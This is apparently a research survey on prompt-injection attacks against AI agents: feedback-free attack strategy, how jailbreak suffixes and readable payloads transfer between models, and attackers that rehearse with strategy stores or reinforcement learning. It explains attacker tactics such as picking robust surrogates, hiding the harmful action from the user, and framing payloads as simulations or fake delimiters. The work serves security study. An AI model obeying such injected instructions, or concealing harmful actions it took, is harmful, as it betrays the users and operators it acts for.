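Without responses from the target, a plan that makes no random choices can produce only one sequence of payloads. An attacker who sent that sequence as a fixed list would succeed in the same cases, so no such plan can beat the best fixed list. Choosing payloads at random doesn't help either, because the attacker could make all the random choices beforehand. That amounts to drawing one fixed list from several, and the average success rate of those lists can't exceed that of the best one.

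The proof doesn't require the attempts to be independent. It also holds if the target blocks more messages after each failure, because the messages on the fixed list are subject to the same restrictions in the same order.

The closest published result is in *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022), which studies how to find out whether at least one of several unknown statements is true by testing them one at a time at the lowest expected cost. Each test i has a cost cᵢ and independently comes out true with probability pᵢ. The best strategy is to run the tests in increasing order of cᵢ/pᵢ until one comes out true. This order is fixed in advance, so there is, in the paper's words, "no benefit to adaptivity". When outcomes are correlated, as they are through the hidden type in the example, a fixed order is still enough,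 but the attacker can't find the best one by ranking each payload separately.

With success-only feedback, the attacker does know when to stop. This doesn't change the chance of success, but it matters if attempts have a downside, for instance if each extra email makes someone more likely to notice the attack. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) gives a formula for a case of this kind. If success is worth 1 and each attempt works 10% of the time, the formula sets the penalty per attempt at about 0.095. An attacker who has to commit to a number of attempts in advance should make only one, for an expected net gain of about 0.005. An attacker who can keep trying until the first success expects about 0.052, ten times as much.

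### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions with uncertain outcomes, measure the value of feedback by the adaptivity gap. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh define it as the largest ratio, over all instances of a problem, between the value of the best plan that can react to outcomes and the value of the best plan fixed in advance. By the fixed-list result, the gap is exactly 1 for an attacker with one target and success-only feedback. In the three-type example, if the response reveals the type, the ratio is 70.8 to 55.6, or about 1.27.

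The ratio of closed-loop to open-loop success can be arbitrarily large when responses reveal enough information. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh describe a problem that can easily be restated as an attack. Suppose an agent has one of n equally likely configurations, each payload works on only one of them, and a harmless first message would make the agent reveal which one it has. An attacker who can send two messages but sees no replies does best by trying two payloads, which succeeds with probability 2/n. If the attacker can read the reply to the harmless message, the second message can carry the right payload and always succeeds. With 20 configurations, the success rates are 10% without feedback and 100% with it.

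*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of a search problem that differ in the same way as open-loop and closed-loop attacks. In the basic version, the searcher goes through items in a fixed order until finding an acceptable one. In the version "with feedback", each item also returns a value that depends on the hidden situation, so the searcher can change the order during the search. For an injection attacker, that value could be an error message, a partial answer or a delay.

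Yes-or-no feedback can also help when an attack has several stages. An attacker might need one email to plant a false entry in an agent's memory and another to exploit it. A success at one stage then no longer ends the attack, so an attacker who can see whether each stage worked can choose the next step based on either result. Hellerstein and colleagues study an abstract version with several separate routes, each of which works only if all its steps do. Even when every test takes the same effort, the best fixed order can require more tests on average than the best adaptive strategy, by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n, where n is the number of steps.

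### Learning across many targets

An attacker with many targets can benefit from success-only feedback even when every attack has a single stage. Suppose the attacker has 100 emails to send to ten agents, and each email works 10% of the time, independently of the rest. Without feedback, the best plan is to send ten emails to each agent. Each agent obeys at least one email with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the attacker succeeds against about 6.5 agents on average. An attacker who sees each success can move on to the next agent immediately, which raises the average to about 8.8.

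Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use a larger version of this example to show how large the gap can become. With more agents and a correspondingly lower success rate per email, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. They prove that the ratio can't go higher if outcomes are independent, returns diminish, and the constraint is simple, such as a limit on the number of attempts. With more complicated constraints, the gap can be large even if outcomes are independent. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs cases in which it grows roughly with the square of log n, where n is the number of items to choose from.

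The benefit can be even larger when targets have something in common. If every agent in a company runs the same product, results from the first few help the attacker choose a payload for the rest. In the three-type example, trying each payload on a few dozen of the company's agents would usually show which type they are. The expected success rate on the remaining agents would then rise from 33% towards 57%.

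### Attackers who can't find the best list

The fixed-list result compares closed-loop plans with the best possible list, which an attacker may not be able to find. Checking every pair is easy with three payloads, but with thousands the attacker needs a shortcut, such as repeatedly adding whichever payload raises F the most. In the example, this method picks payload 2 and then payload 1, which is the best pair. Because F has diminishing returns, a classic result cited by Asadpour and Nazerzadeh guarantees that the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best list's value. They also cite a proof that no efficient method can guarantee more for every problem of this kind.

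An attacker may instead want the shortest average wait until the first success. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) restates a proof that guaranteeing an average wait less than four times the shortest possible is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Feedback makes the calculation harder. Chawla and colleagues report that efficient methods can get within a constant factor of the best fixed order, but their best guarantee for plans that react to feedback weakens as the number of possible situations grows.

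These results also assume that the attacker knows s(p, θ), the chance that payload p works in situation θ. In practice, the attacker has to guess it or estimate it on a surrogate, perhaps using strategies learned in rehearsal, as Hou and colleagues do.

A closed-loop attack can therefore beat an actual fixed list even when its only feedback is "failed". An attacker who asks a language model for a new payload after each failure may well do better than one who sends ten hastily written payloads. But the first attacker could have generated the same payloads before contacting the target, by telling the language model that each draft had failed, and then sent them as a fixed list. The advantage comes from the work put into the payloads, not from the target's responses.

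## When does an attack built on one model work on another?

A blind attacker can test payloads only on a surrogate, so the attack depends mainly on transfer, the tendency of payloads that do well on the surrogate to do well on the target too. The success rates don't have to match. A newsletter draft that works 60% of the time on the author's own agent and 6% on the subscribers' agents is still the right one to send if every other draft does worse on the subscribers' agents.

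### Substitute models

Research on transfer began with image classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing that a picture altered to fool one classifier can also fool another, even one built with a different machine-learning method.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this to attack commercial services. Their attacker can submit pictures to a classifier and see the label it assigns to each, but knows neither its design nor its training data. The attacker

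1. collects a few pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit
2. asks the target to label them
3. trains a substitute classifier on the labelled pictures
4. works out which small changes to each picture would most affect the substitute's output, adds the changed pictures to the collection, and returns to step 2
5. after several rounds, alters pictures to fool the substitute and sends them to the target

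A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the altered pictures. When the substitute was logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, Amazon's service mislabelled 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The number and size of the layers in a neural-network substitute made little difference. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

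The labels in step 2 are feedback from the target, so this attack is not blind. But the attacker can collect them using harmless pictures, and can then send all the altered pictures before the target responds to any of them.

Training a substitute in this way is impractical for large language models. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies could imitate GPT-3. An attacker would more likely download an open model or pay for access to a commercial one. This is far cheaper, but a downloaded model hasn't learned from the target's own labels, as Papernot and colleagues' substitute had. It resembles the target only to the extent that the two developers trained their models in similar ways.

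### Why altered pictures transfer

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the boundaries of different classifiers lie. In one test on handwritten digits, an attacker had to move a picture an average distance of 1.64 to cross the first classifier's boundary. The second classifier's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point. The attacker was allowed to move the picture by up to 5, which was easily enough to cross both. Training the second classifier to resist attacks widened the gap to 0.63, but attacks still transferred.

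The researchers also counted the independent directions in which an attacker could change a picture to fool a classifier. For one pair of simple networks, an average of about 44 directions per picture fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the averages were about 15 and 2.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two classifiers' decision boundaries lie relative to the altered picture. This nearly restates the definition of transfer, and it doesn't explain why two separately trained classifiers should have similar boundaries.

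Two papers from 2019 offer more of an explanation. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, summarise both. Demontis and colleagues argued that transfer depends on factors such as the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients, the directions in which a small change raises each model's error fastest. If φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, a small change that follows the surrogate's gradient has about

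cos φ

times the effect on the target that the best change of the same size would have. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attacker gets half the effect without ever seeing the target's gradient. At 90 degrees, the attacker gets none of it.

Ilyas and colleagues found that different models tend to learn the same non-robust features. These are patterns, such as a faint texture, that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. If two classifiers rely on the same texture, a change that reverses it misleads both.

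The three explanations are compatible. Models that learn the same fragile features from similar data tend to have similar gradients and nearby boundaries. But transfer isn't guaranteed, even when both classifiers are accurate and vulnerable to attack. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a set of digit images on which attacks did not transfer between a linear classifier and a quadratic one.

### Optimised suffixes for language models

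GCG, a gradient-guided method that swaps tokens, usually produces a meaningless string that the attacker adds to the end of a request. Zou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, optimised such suffixes on an open model, Vicuna, and tried them on commercial models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) put the effect of the suffixes at around 24% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, using their own measure of how much a response helps with a harmful request. That single figure doesn't show whether the four models differed, and all four are now obsolete.

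Later experiments also found that attacks transfer, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of models from a family of 16 that accept both pictures and text, then tried them on the other 14 without any pictures. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. It tended to be higher on models built around the same underlying language model as those the attack was optimised on. Ball and colleagues compared two small models and found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, the harder one to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes optimised on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2.

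Transfer may also depend on what the attacker optimises. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response with a given compliant answer, and it weights every token of that answer equally. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, give more weight to the tokens that the model is least likely to produce. These are mostly formatting, such as the word "step", which is common to answers on many subjects. They report that their suffixes transfer better than GCG's to both new questions and new models. Their surrogates were three models of about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

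### What predicts whether a suffix will transfer

Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads text. They built on earlier research on the "refusal direction", which is a model's average activations over a set of harmful requests minus its average over a set of harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

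The researchers took 100 harmful requests and four open models with between one and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried the suffixes on requests other than the ones GCG had optimised them for, and tested whether four measurements predicted success:

- how similar the two requests are in meaning
- how strongly the new request, without a suffix, activates the refusal direction
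- how far the suffix pushes the activations away from refusal
- how far the suffix moves the activations in other directions

The push away from refusal was the best predictor overall. When it was the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. Similarity of meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in success.

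These figures describe transfer between requests on a single model. Transfer between models was tested on far fewer pairs of suffix and request, with 9,900 in each direction compared with 990,000 for transfer between requests. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push away from refusal again predicted success. So few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no measurement was a statistically significant predictor of success.

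Correlations like these don't show that the push causes the transfer, so the researchers also changed GCG's objective to reward suffixes for pushing Llama 3.2 away from refusal. With the best setting, the share of successful pairs rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, or from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. Rewarding movement in other directions raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, but that test had only 2,000 pairs. When either reward was too large, the suffixes did worse than those from ordinary GCG. The researchers also reworded the requests, and versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

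The interventions support the explanation, but the improvements are small in absolute terms, and the changed objective was tested only on the model used to produce the suffixes. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to indirect injection, because a suffix that suppresses refusal may not make a model more likely to follow a harmless request such as the pineapple prank.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

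Text jailbreaks can transfer between language models, but two research teams found that pictures optimised to jailbreak one model that accepts images did not work on others. To explain this difference, Gupta and colleagues propose that an attack can transfer if it changes the input, but usually not if it changes a model's internal representation of that input, because each model has its own internal coordinates.

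They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and its output is the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network computes exactly the same outputs from a rotated version of those numbers, and adjusts its weights to match. Any change to x affects both networks equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For the δ that does the most damage to the first network, the ratio between the two effects is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. With a random rotation, this ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about

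√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the raw pictures worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to build the attacks, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. For language models, they optimised "soft prompts", lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost always failed on independently developed models.

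Soft prompts did transfer when two models had similar internals. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, saved during fine-tuning on three different datasets. The average cosine similarity between the internal representations of any two versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

An attacker who plants an injection in an email can't insert numbers into the model, so the failure of soft prompts doesn't affect them. The finding matters more for payloads hidden in pictures. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, a separate component converts each picture into numbers for the language model, and that conversion differs greatly from one model to the next. They did not test models that process pictures and text together from the start.

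### Optimising on several surrogates at once

An attacker can also optimise a payload on several surrogates together, for either average or worst-case success. This is meant to favour tricks that work on all of them over tricks specific to one.

The cosine formula gives a rough idea of when this helps. Suppose a share r of each model's squared gradient is common to all models and the rest is unrelated from model to model. An attacker who averages the gradients of k surrogates then gets

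r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

of the effect that the best direct attack would have on the target. If r is 25%, one surrogate gives 25% of the effect, four give about 38%, and no number can give more than 50%. If r is zero, extra surrogates add nothing. If r is already 90%, they can raise the effect only from 90% to about 95%. The formula assumes small, smooth changes, so for text it is only an analogy.

The experiments that Gupta and colleagues describe fit this pattern at both extremes. Among their ten nearly identical image classifiers, attacks already transferred well from a single surrogate, and using three, five or seven made no visible difference. In the earlier research on picture jailbreaks, even an ensemble of eight models produced little or no transfer. Several surrogates should help most in between, where the models have something in common but each also has quirks that a payload could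 exploit. Gupta and colleagues' text suffixes may be such a case, but they optimised every suffix on two models at once and had none optimised on one for comparison.

### Plain-language payloads in two public competitions

Most of the injections found on the open web are readable instructions. The best evidence on how these transfer between models comes from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The attacks included injections and messages typed directly to the agent. Participants saw each response immediately, so they worked in a closed loop.

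The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them, unchanged, on 19 models. They found that

- attacks that had worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones as well
- attacks transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source

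Ten attacks per scenario were enough to break most of the models in nearly every scenario. For most models, the selection included attacks that had already worked on that model, which made success more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were not used in the competition, so every attack tried on them had been developed against other models. The organisers report that the attacks worked well on these two models too.

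The second competition dealt only with indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To count as a success, a payload usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final response from revealing it.

The researchers selected 2,679 successful payloads and ran each once on up to 15 models. The payloads succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Each model's rate includes payloads that participants had originally found on that same model. About 67 payloads worked on Opus, and at least 22 of these were among the 44 in the set that had already worked on it. Payloads found on other models therefore succeeded on Opus less than 2% of the time.

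The results depend heavily on which model a payload had first beaten:

| Model the payload first worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

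An attacker who can choose a surrogate should therefore choose one that is hard to attack. During the competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Opus succeeded, but payloads that had succeeded on Sonnet worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because participants could switch between models, and so may have adapted a payload to several models before submitting it.

In the reruns, many payloads failed on the same model they had originally worked on, so a failure on a new model doesn't always mean a failure to transfer. If a payload works half of the time on its original model, a 50% success rate on another model is perfect transfer.

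A blind attacker faces a harder problem than the participants behind these figures did. The participants saw the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and each payload ran in the same scenario on every model. The newsletter's author has none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to switch off their filters, which a deployed product might keep on.

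A payload can also stop working on its original target after the model is updated. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an earlier competition with hand-written prompts, in which prompts that had fooled ChatGPT often failed on a newer version. The rankings from the second Gray Swan competition cover models from late 2025, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

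### Do readable payloads transfer better?

Developers train most language models to follow instructions, often on similar material. A readable payload might transfer well because it exploits this common behaviour, while a meaningless suffix relies more on the quirks of one model.

The best evidence for this is a group of 63 nearly identical payloads from the second competition. They all present the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest the cause is a weakness in something the models share, such as instruction-following training. However, a single participant wrote all 63, so the group's size partly reflects how persistently that person used the template. The group also contains only successes, so it does not show how often the template failed.

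The one-way pattern of transfer also fits the explanation, but it could have other causes. Suppose that each payload has a strength, each model has a resistance, and a payload works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Payloads that work on the most resistant model would then work on all the others, while most payloads that work on a weak model would fail on more resistant ones. This pattern would appear whatever made the models resistant.

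Some findings point to differences between models instead. In the second competition, Claude and GPT models were especially susceptible to payloads that imitate the markers separating parts of the input, while the open models had other weak points. Payloads that imitate a model's private reasoning had the highest success rate during the competition, but were slightly less successful than other strategies when rerun across models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because the expected format for such reasoning differs between models.

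Gupta and colleagues found that some of their successful suffixes produced harmful, detailed responses that did not resemble the answer each suffix had been optimised to produce. They conclude that such suffixes act as a general override of the model's instructions. If so, an optimised suffix and a readable payload could exploit the same weakness.

None of these studies compares readable and optimised payloads fairly. The suffix experiments mostly used small open models and harmful requests, while the competitions used much larger models, agents with tools, and people who could revise their payloads after each response. A fair test would take readable and optimised payloads with the same goal and the same success rate on one surrogate, then run both on the same new models. The competitions show that readable payloads often transfer between developers' models, especially from robust models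 to weaker ones, but without such a test we can't tell whether they transfer because they are readable.

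## How far can rehearsal replace live feedback?

An attacker who rehearses, as the newsletter's author can with an agent at home, may get better feedback than a live attack would provide. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a language model to write injections for AgentDojo and scores each payload on whether the agent carried out the attacker's action and whether it also finished the user's task. Usually only someone who controls the agent, such as an attacker with a copy or a developer testing a product, can see whether the user's task succeeded. This matters to the attacker because a user whose task comes back unfinished is more likely to investigate.

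What an attacker learns in rehearsal may not hold for the target, because it comes from another agent or from the same agent in another situation.

### Three kinds of rehearsal

| Rehearsal on | Shared with the target | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with different tasks | The model | The user's request, the system message, the tools, the filters and the text around the payload |
| The same product under another account | Usually the model, system message, standard tools and filters | The user's request, the contents of the account, local settings, and any change since the rehearsal |
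| A different model | Whatever the two models have in common | Everything in the first row, and how the target's model responds to a given wording |

Rehearsal on the same product comes closest to the real attack. The attacker doesn't have to know what the system message contains, because the product supplies it. But the victim's employer may have added filters, and the provider may have moved some customers to a newer version. The provider can also see the rehearsal and might notice thousands of injections sent to one account.

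The experiments below all ran on benchmarks, so they measure rehearsal on the same model or a different model. None compares success on an attacker's own account with success on a stranger's.

### SAVOR: one attempt after a round of study

The one-shot system built by Hou and colleagues is called SAVOR. On Agent Security Bench, it builds and uses its store of strategies as follows:

1. It collects the results of 1,600 training runs, covering five styles of fixed payload for each of 320 tools that an attacker might want the agent to use.
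2. A language model reviews each result. For a success, it describes the payload's framing and tone, how well it fitted the user's task, and any suspicious wording. For a failure, it reads a record of the agent's behaviour, works out why the agent refused, and suggests an improvement.
3. The system groups the reviews by the agent's role and the attack's topic. For each group it writes three sets of strategies, drawn from the successes, the failures and both together.
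4. It tries all three sets on separate validation cases and puts the most successful one into the store.
5. The researchers freeze the store. For each test case, one language model selects and combines strategies, and another writes the single payload.

The 200 test cases use 40 attacker tools that did not appear in training. Hou and colleagues built a second benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, with 60 test cases whose attack goals were new, although two of the three tools had appeared in training. OpenClaw-IPI actually executes its tools, and an attack counts as successful only if the record shows the exact action the attacker wanted. The agent's instructions include a warning that tool results may contain injections.

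The researchers tested two defences. One puts markers around the user's task and tells the agent to follow only what is inside them, and the other adds a written warning to the prompt. These are the average success rates across both:

| Benchmark | Target model | SAVOR | Strongest competing method | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
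| Agent Security Bench | Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-5.4-mini | 56.5% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.5% | 75.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | Qwen3.5-Flash | 60.8% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.2% | 46.7% | 38.3% |

SAVOR came first in all six settings, by between 2.5 and 11.8 percentage points. Two of the competing methods, RedAgent and IterInject, had five attempts at each test case and could revise their payloads between attempts. One of them was the runner-up in only one setting, GPT-5.4-mini on Agent Security Bench. In the other five, the runner-up was another method that rehearsed and then made a single attempt.

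Preparation can therefore help an attacker more than a few live revisions, at least when the live methods are weak. RedAgent was originally designed for jailbreaking, and in this comparison IterInject filled in templates instead of using a language model to write its payloads. Neither method included rehearsal. On Agent Security Bench, each used 1,000 runs on the test cases, while SAVOR used the 1,600 training runs, 200 test runs and its validation runs, which the researchers leave out of their count. A stronger attacker would rehearse first and then revise live, but the comparison doesn't include one.

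SAVOR beats the fixed template by an average of 23.1 points on Agent Security Bench and 28.6 on OpenClaw-IPI. Part of that lead may come from using a language model to fit each payload to the user's request, which the template does not do.

Studying failures helped on one benchmark. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the marker defence, SAVOR succeeded in 81.7% of the OpenClaw-IPI cases when it drew strategies from both successes and failures, and in 66.7% when it used either alone, a difference of nine cases out of 60. On Agent Security Bench, the same restrictions lowered the success rate by two points or less. An outsider can seldom see failures in a live attack, so rehearsal supplies information here that live feedback often can't.

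Further rounds of rehearsal added little on Agent Security Bench. Success on the training cases was 74.1% in the second round and 75.9% in the fifth. More than a fifth of the cases changed outcome from each round to the next, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

### What SAVOR's results leave open

Each figure comes from a single run. The narrowest lead, 2.5 points, is a difference of three successes out of 120, and Hou and colleagues advise readers to treat it as a tie. The widest lead, 11.8 points, is a difference of 47 successes out of 400, which is much harder to explain by chance.

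Hou and colleagues appear to have rehearsed on the same model they then attacked, and they report no test of strategies learned on one model and used on another. Their results are therefore evidence about how rehearsed strategies work with new tools and goals on a familiar model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the payloads and was also the target in the setting with the widest lead.

The attacker also knew the user's instruction for every test case. On Agent Security Bench, the test software put the payload into every tool result except the last, so a single run could expose the agent to it several times. Both defences consist only of wording in the prompt, with no retraining or input filtering.

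### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Other researchers instead store the results of rehearsal in a model's parameters. An attacker model writes a payload, the target runs on it, and the attacker model receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes the attacker model more likely to write the kinds of payload that earned rewards. Success-only feedback is still useful in training because a success on one case can improve the attacker model's payloads for the next.

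RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate attacker model for each target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the settings for one use of it, in which a Llama model learns to rewrite the fixed instructions in InjecAgent. The attacker is also rewarded for success on a weaker model, so it gets some rewards early on, when the target resists everything. Success on the target counts three times as much. Training used 310 cases, with another 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Eight payloads per case and 20 passes through the training cases make roughly 50,000 attempts. An attacker limited to one attempt a week, through a weekly newsletter, would need about a thousand years to make that many, so this kind of learning has to take place in rehearsal.

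*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results as success rates of up to 92% against GPT-5-series models and 77% against Claude Sonnet 4.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) needs far less training material, using 100 question-answering examples to train a four-billion-parameter attacker model. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model whose developers trained it to ignore injected instructions. During training, the attacker model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Once trained, it writes a payload from the user's request, the surrounding text and the attacker's goal, without querying the target again.

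The researchers then tested PISmith on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it. A single PISmith payload succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer. Three search methods, which revised their payloads against the target separately for each test case, averaged between 11% and 21% and used more queries to the target in total than PISmith did. As with SAVOR, a rehearsed attacker with one attempt beat attackers that had live feedback, but it had rehearsed on the same model it attacked. Most of these tests involved answering questions or summarising documents, with no tools.

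On agents, the results depended on how varied the rehearsal was. When PISmith trained only on AgentDojo's office tasks, a single payload succeeded against GPT-5-nano 24% of the time across the whole benchmark. The rate rose to 52% when training also included software-development tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Adding these tasks increased the amount of training data as well as its variety, so the gain can't be attributed to variety alone.

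### When every rehearsal fails

Both methods build on an algorithm called GRPO, which has the attacker model write a group of K payloads for the same case and compares them. If rᵢ is the reward for payload i, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If one payload out of eight succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the attacker model learns nothing.

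When each payload has a probability s of success, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

A group of eight payloads has about a 57% chance of containing at least one success if each payload succeeds 10% of the time, but only a 0.8% chance if each succeeds 0.1% of the time. PISmith gives rare successes extra weight and keeps the payloads varied while successes are scarce, which makes better use of the few that occur. In the tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, GRPO without these changes averaged a 5% success rate.

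They don't help if no attack succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra. On AgentDyn's 560 cases, RL-Hammer and PISmith scored 0% against both models.

The researchers then trained one attacker on a sequence of targets, each harder than the last. After the attacker had trained on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in that order, a single payload succeeded against Terra 18.3% of the time, and at least one of ten payloads succeeded in 45.0% of cases. When the researchers left Luna out of the sequence, these figures fell to 0.9% and 1.6%. The attacker can learn from the next target only if it occasionally succeeds against it, so ordering the targets by difficulty is not enough by itself.

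An attacker can do better by rehearsing on a slightly easier copy of the target than on an exact one. Shilov and colleagues found this when testing their own defence, which reduces the attention a model pays to untrusted text. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B with this defence succeeded against it only 3% of the time, while one trained against the same model with a different defence, SecAlign, succeeded against Shilov and colleagues' defence 10% of the time.

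The zero results also depend on the experiment. Shilov and colleagues measured 36% for RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna. They used InjecAgent, which tests a single decision instead of a long task, and paired the target with a different easy model.

### Rehearsing on a different model

*Climbing the Hill* also provides the best evidence on models that the attacker never trained against. The researchers took the attacker from the end of the Terra sequence and used it, without further training, on six new targets. These are the success rates for a single payload:

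- DeepSeek-v4-flash: 71.4%
- Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against adaptive injection: 49.0%
- GPT-6-Luna: 21.4%
- Muse-Spark-1.2: 14.2%
- GLM-5.3-flash: 7.7%
- Gemini-3.6-flash: 6.6%

The attacker model had almost no success on any of these models before training. Once trained, it succeeded more often on three of the new models than on Terra, which fits the pattern in the Gray Swan competitions, where payloads that beat resistant models tended to work on weaker ones. The attacker knew the user's request in each case, though.

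The researchers also continued the training against one of the six, Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised the success rate of a single payload from 14.2% to 61.9%. Rehearsal on other models alone had produced a working attack, but it succeeded only about a quarter as often as one also rehearsed on the target.

### How much a mismatch costs

A simple way to measure how much imperfect rehearsal weakens an attack is to divide the success rate of an attack rehearsed elsewhere by that of one rehearsed on the target itself. The table gives this ratio for several experiments.

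| Method and benchmark | Rehearsed against | Used against | Success | Success after rehearsal on the target | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR, Agent Security Bench | Marker defence | Warning defence | 72.5% | 76.0% | 95% |
| SAVOR, OpenClaw-IPI | Marker defence | Warning defence | 68.3% | 83.3% | 82% |
| RL-Hammer, InjecAgent | GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | The same model with SecAlign | 27% | 85% | 32% |
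| RL-Hammer, InjecAgent | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | The same model with SecAlign | 4% | 82% | 5% |
| RL-Hammer, InjecAgent | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.6-Luna | 1% | 36% | 3% |
| RL-Hammer, InjecAgent | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 95% | 92% |
| PISmith with a sequence of targets, AgentDyn | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 61.9% | 23% |

The SAVOR figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They are high partly because the two defences are similar, since both change the prompt but not the model. Even so, on OpenClaw-IPI the transferred strategies only matched the strongest competing method, which was rehearsed under the defence actually in use. Hou and colleagues did not test transfer in the other direction.

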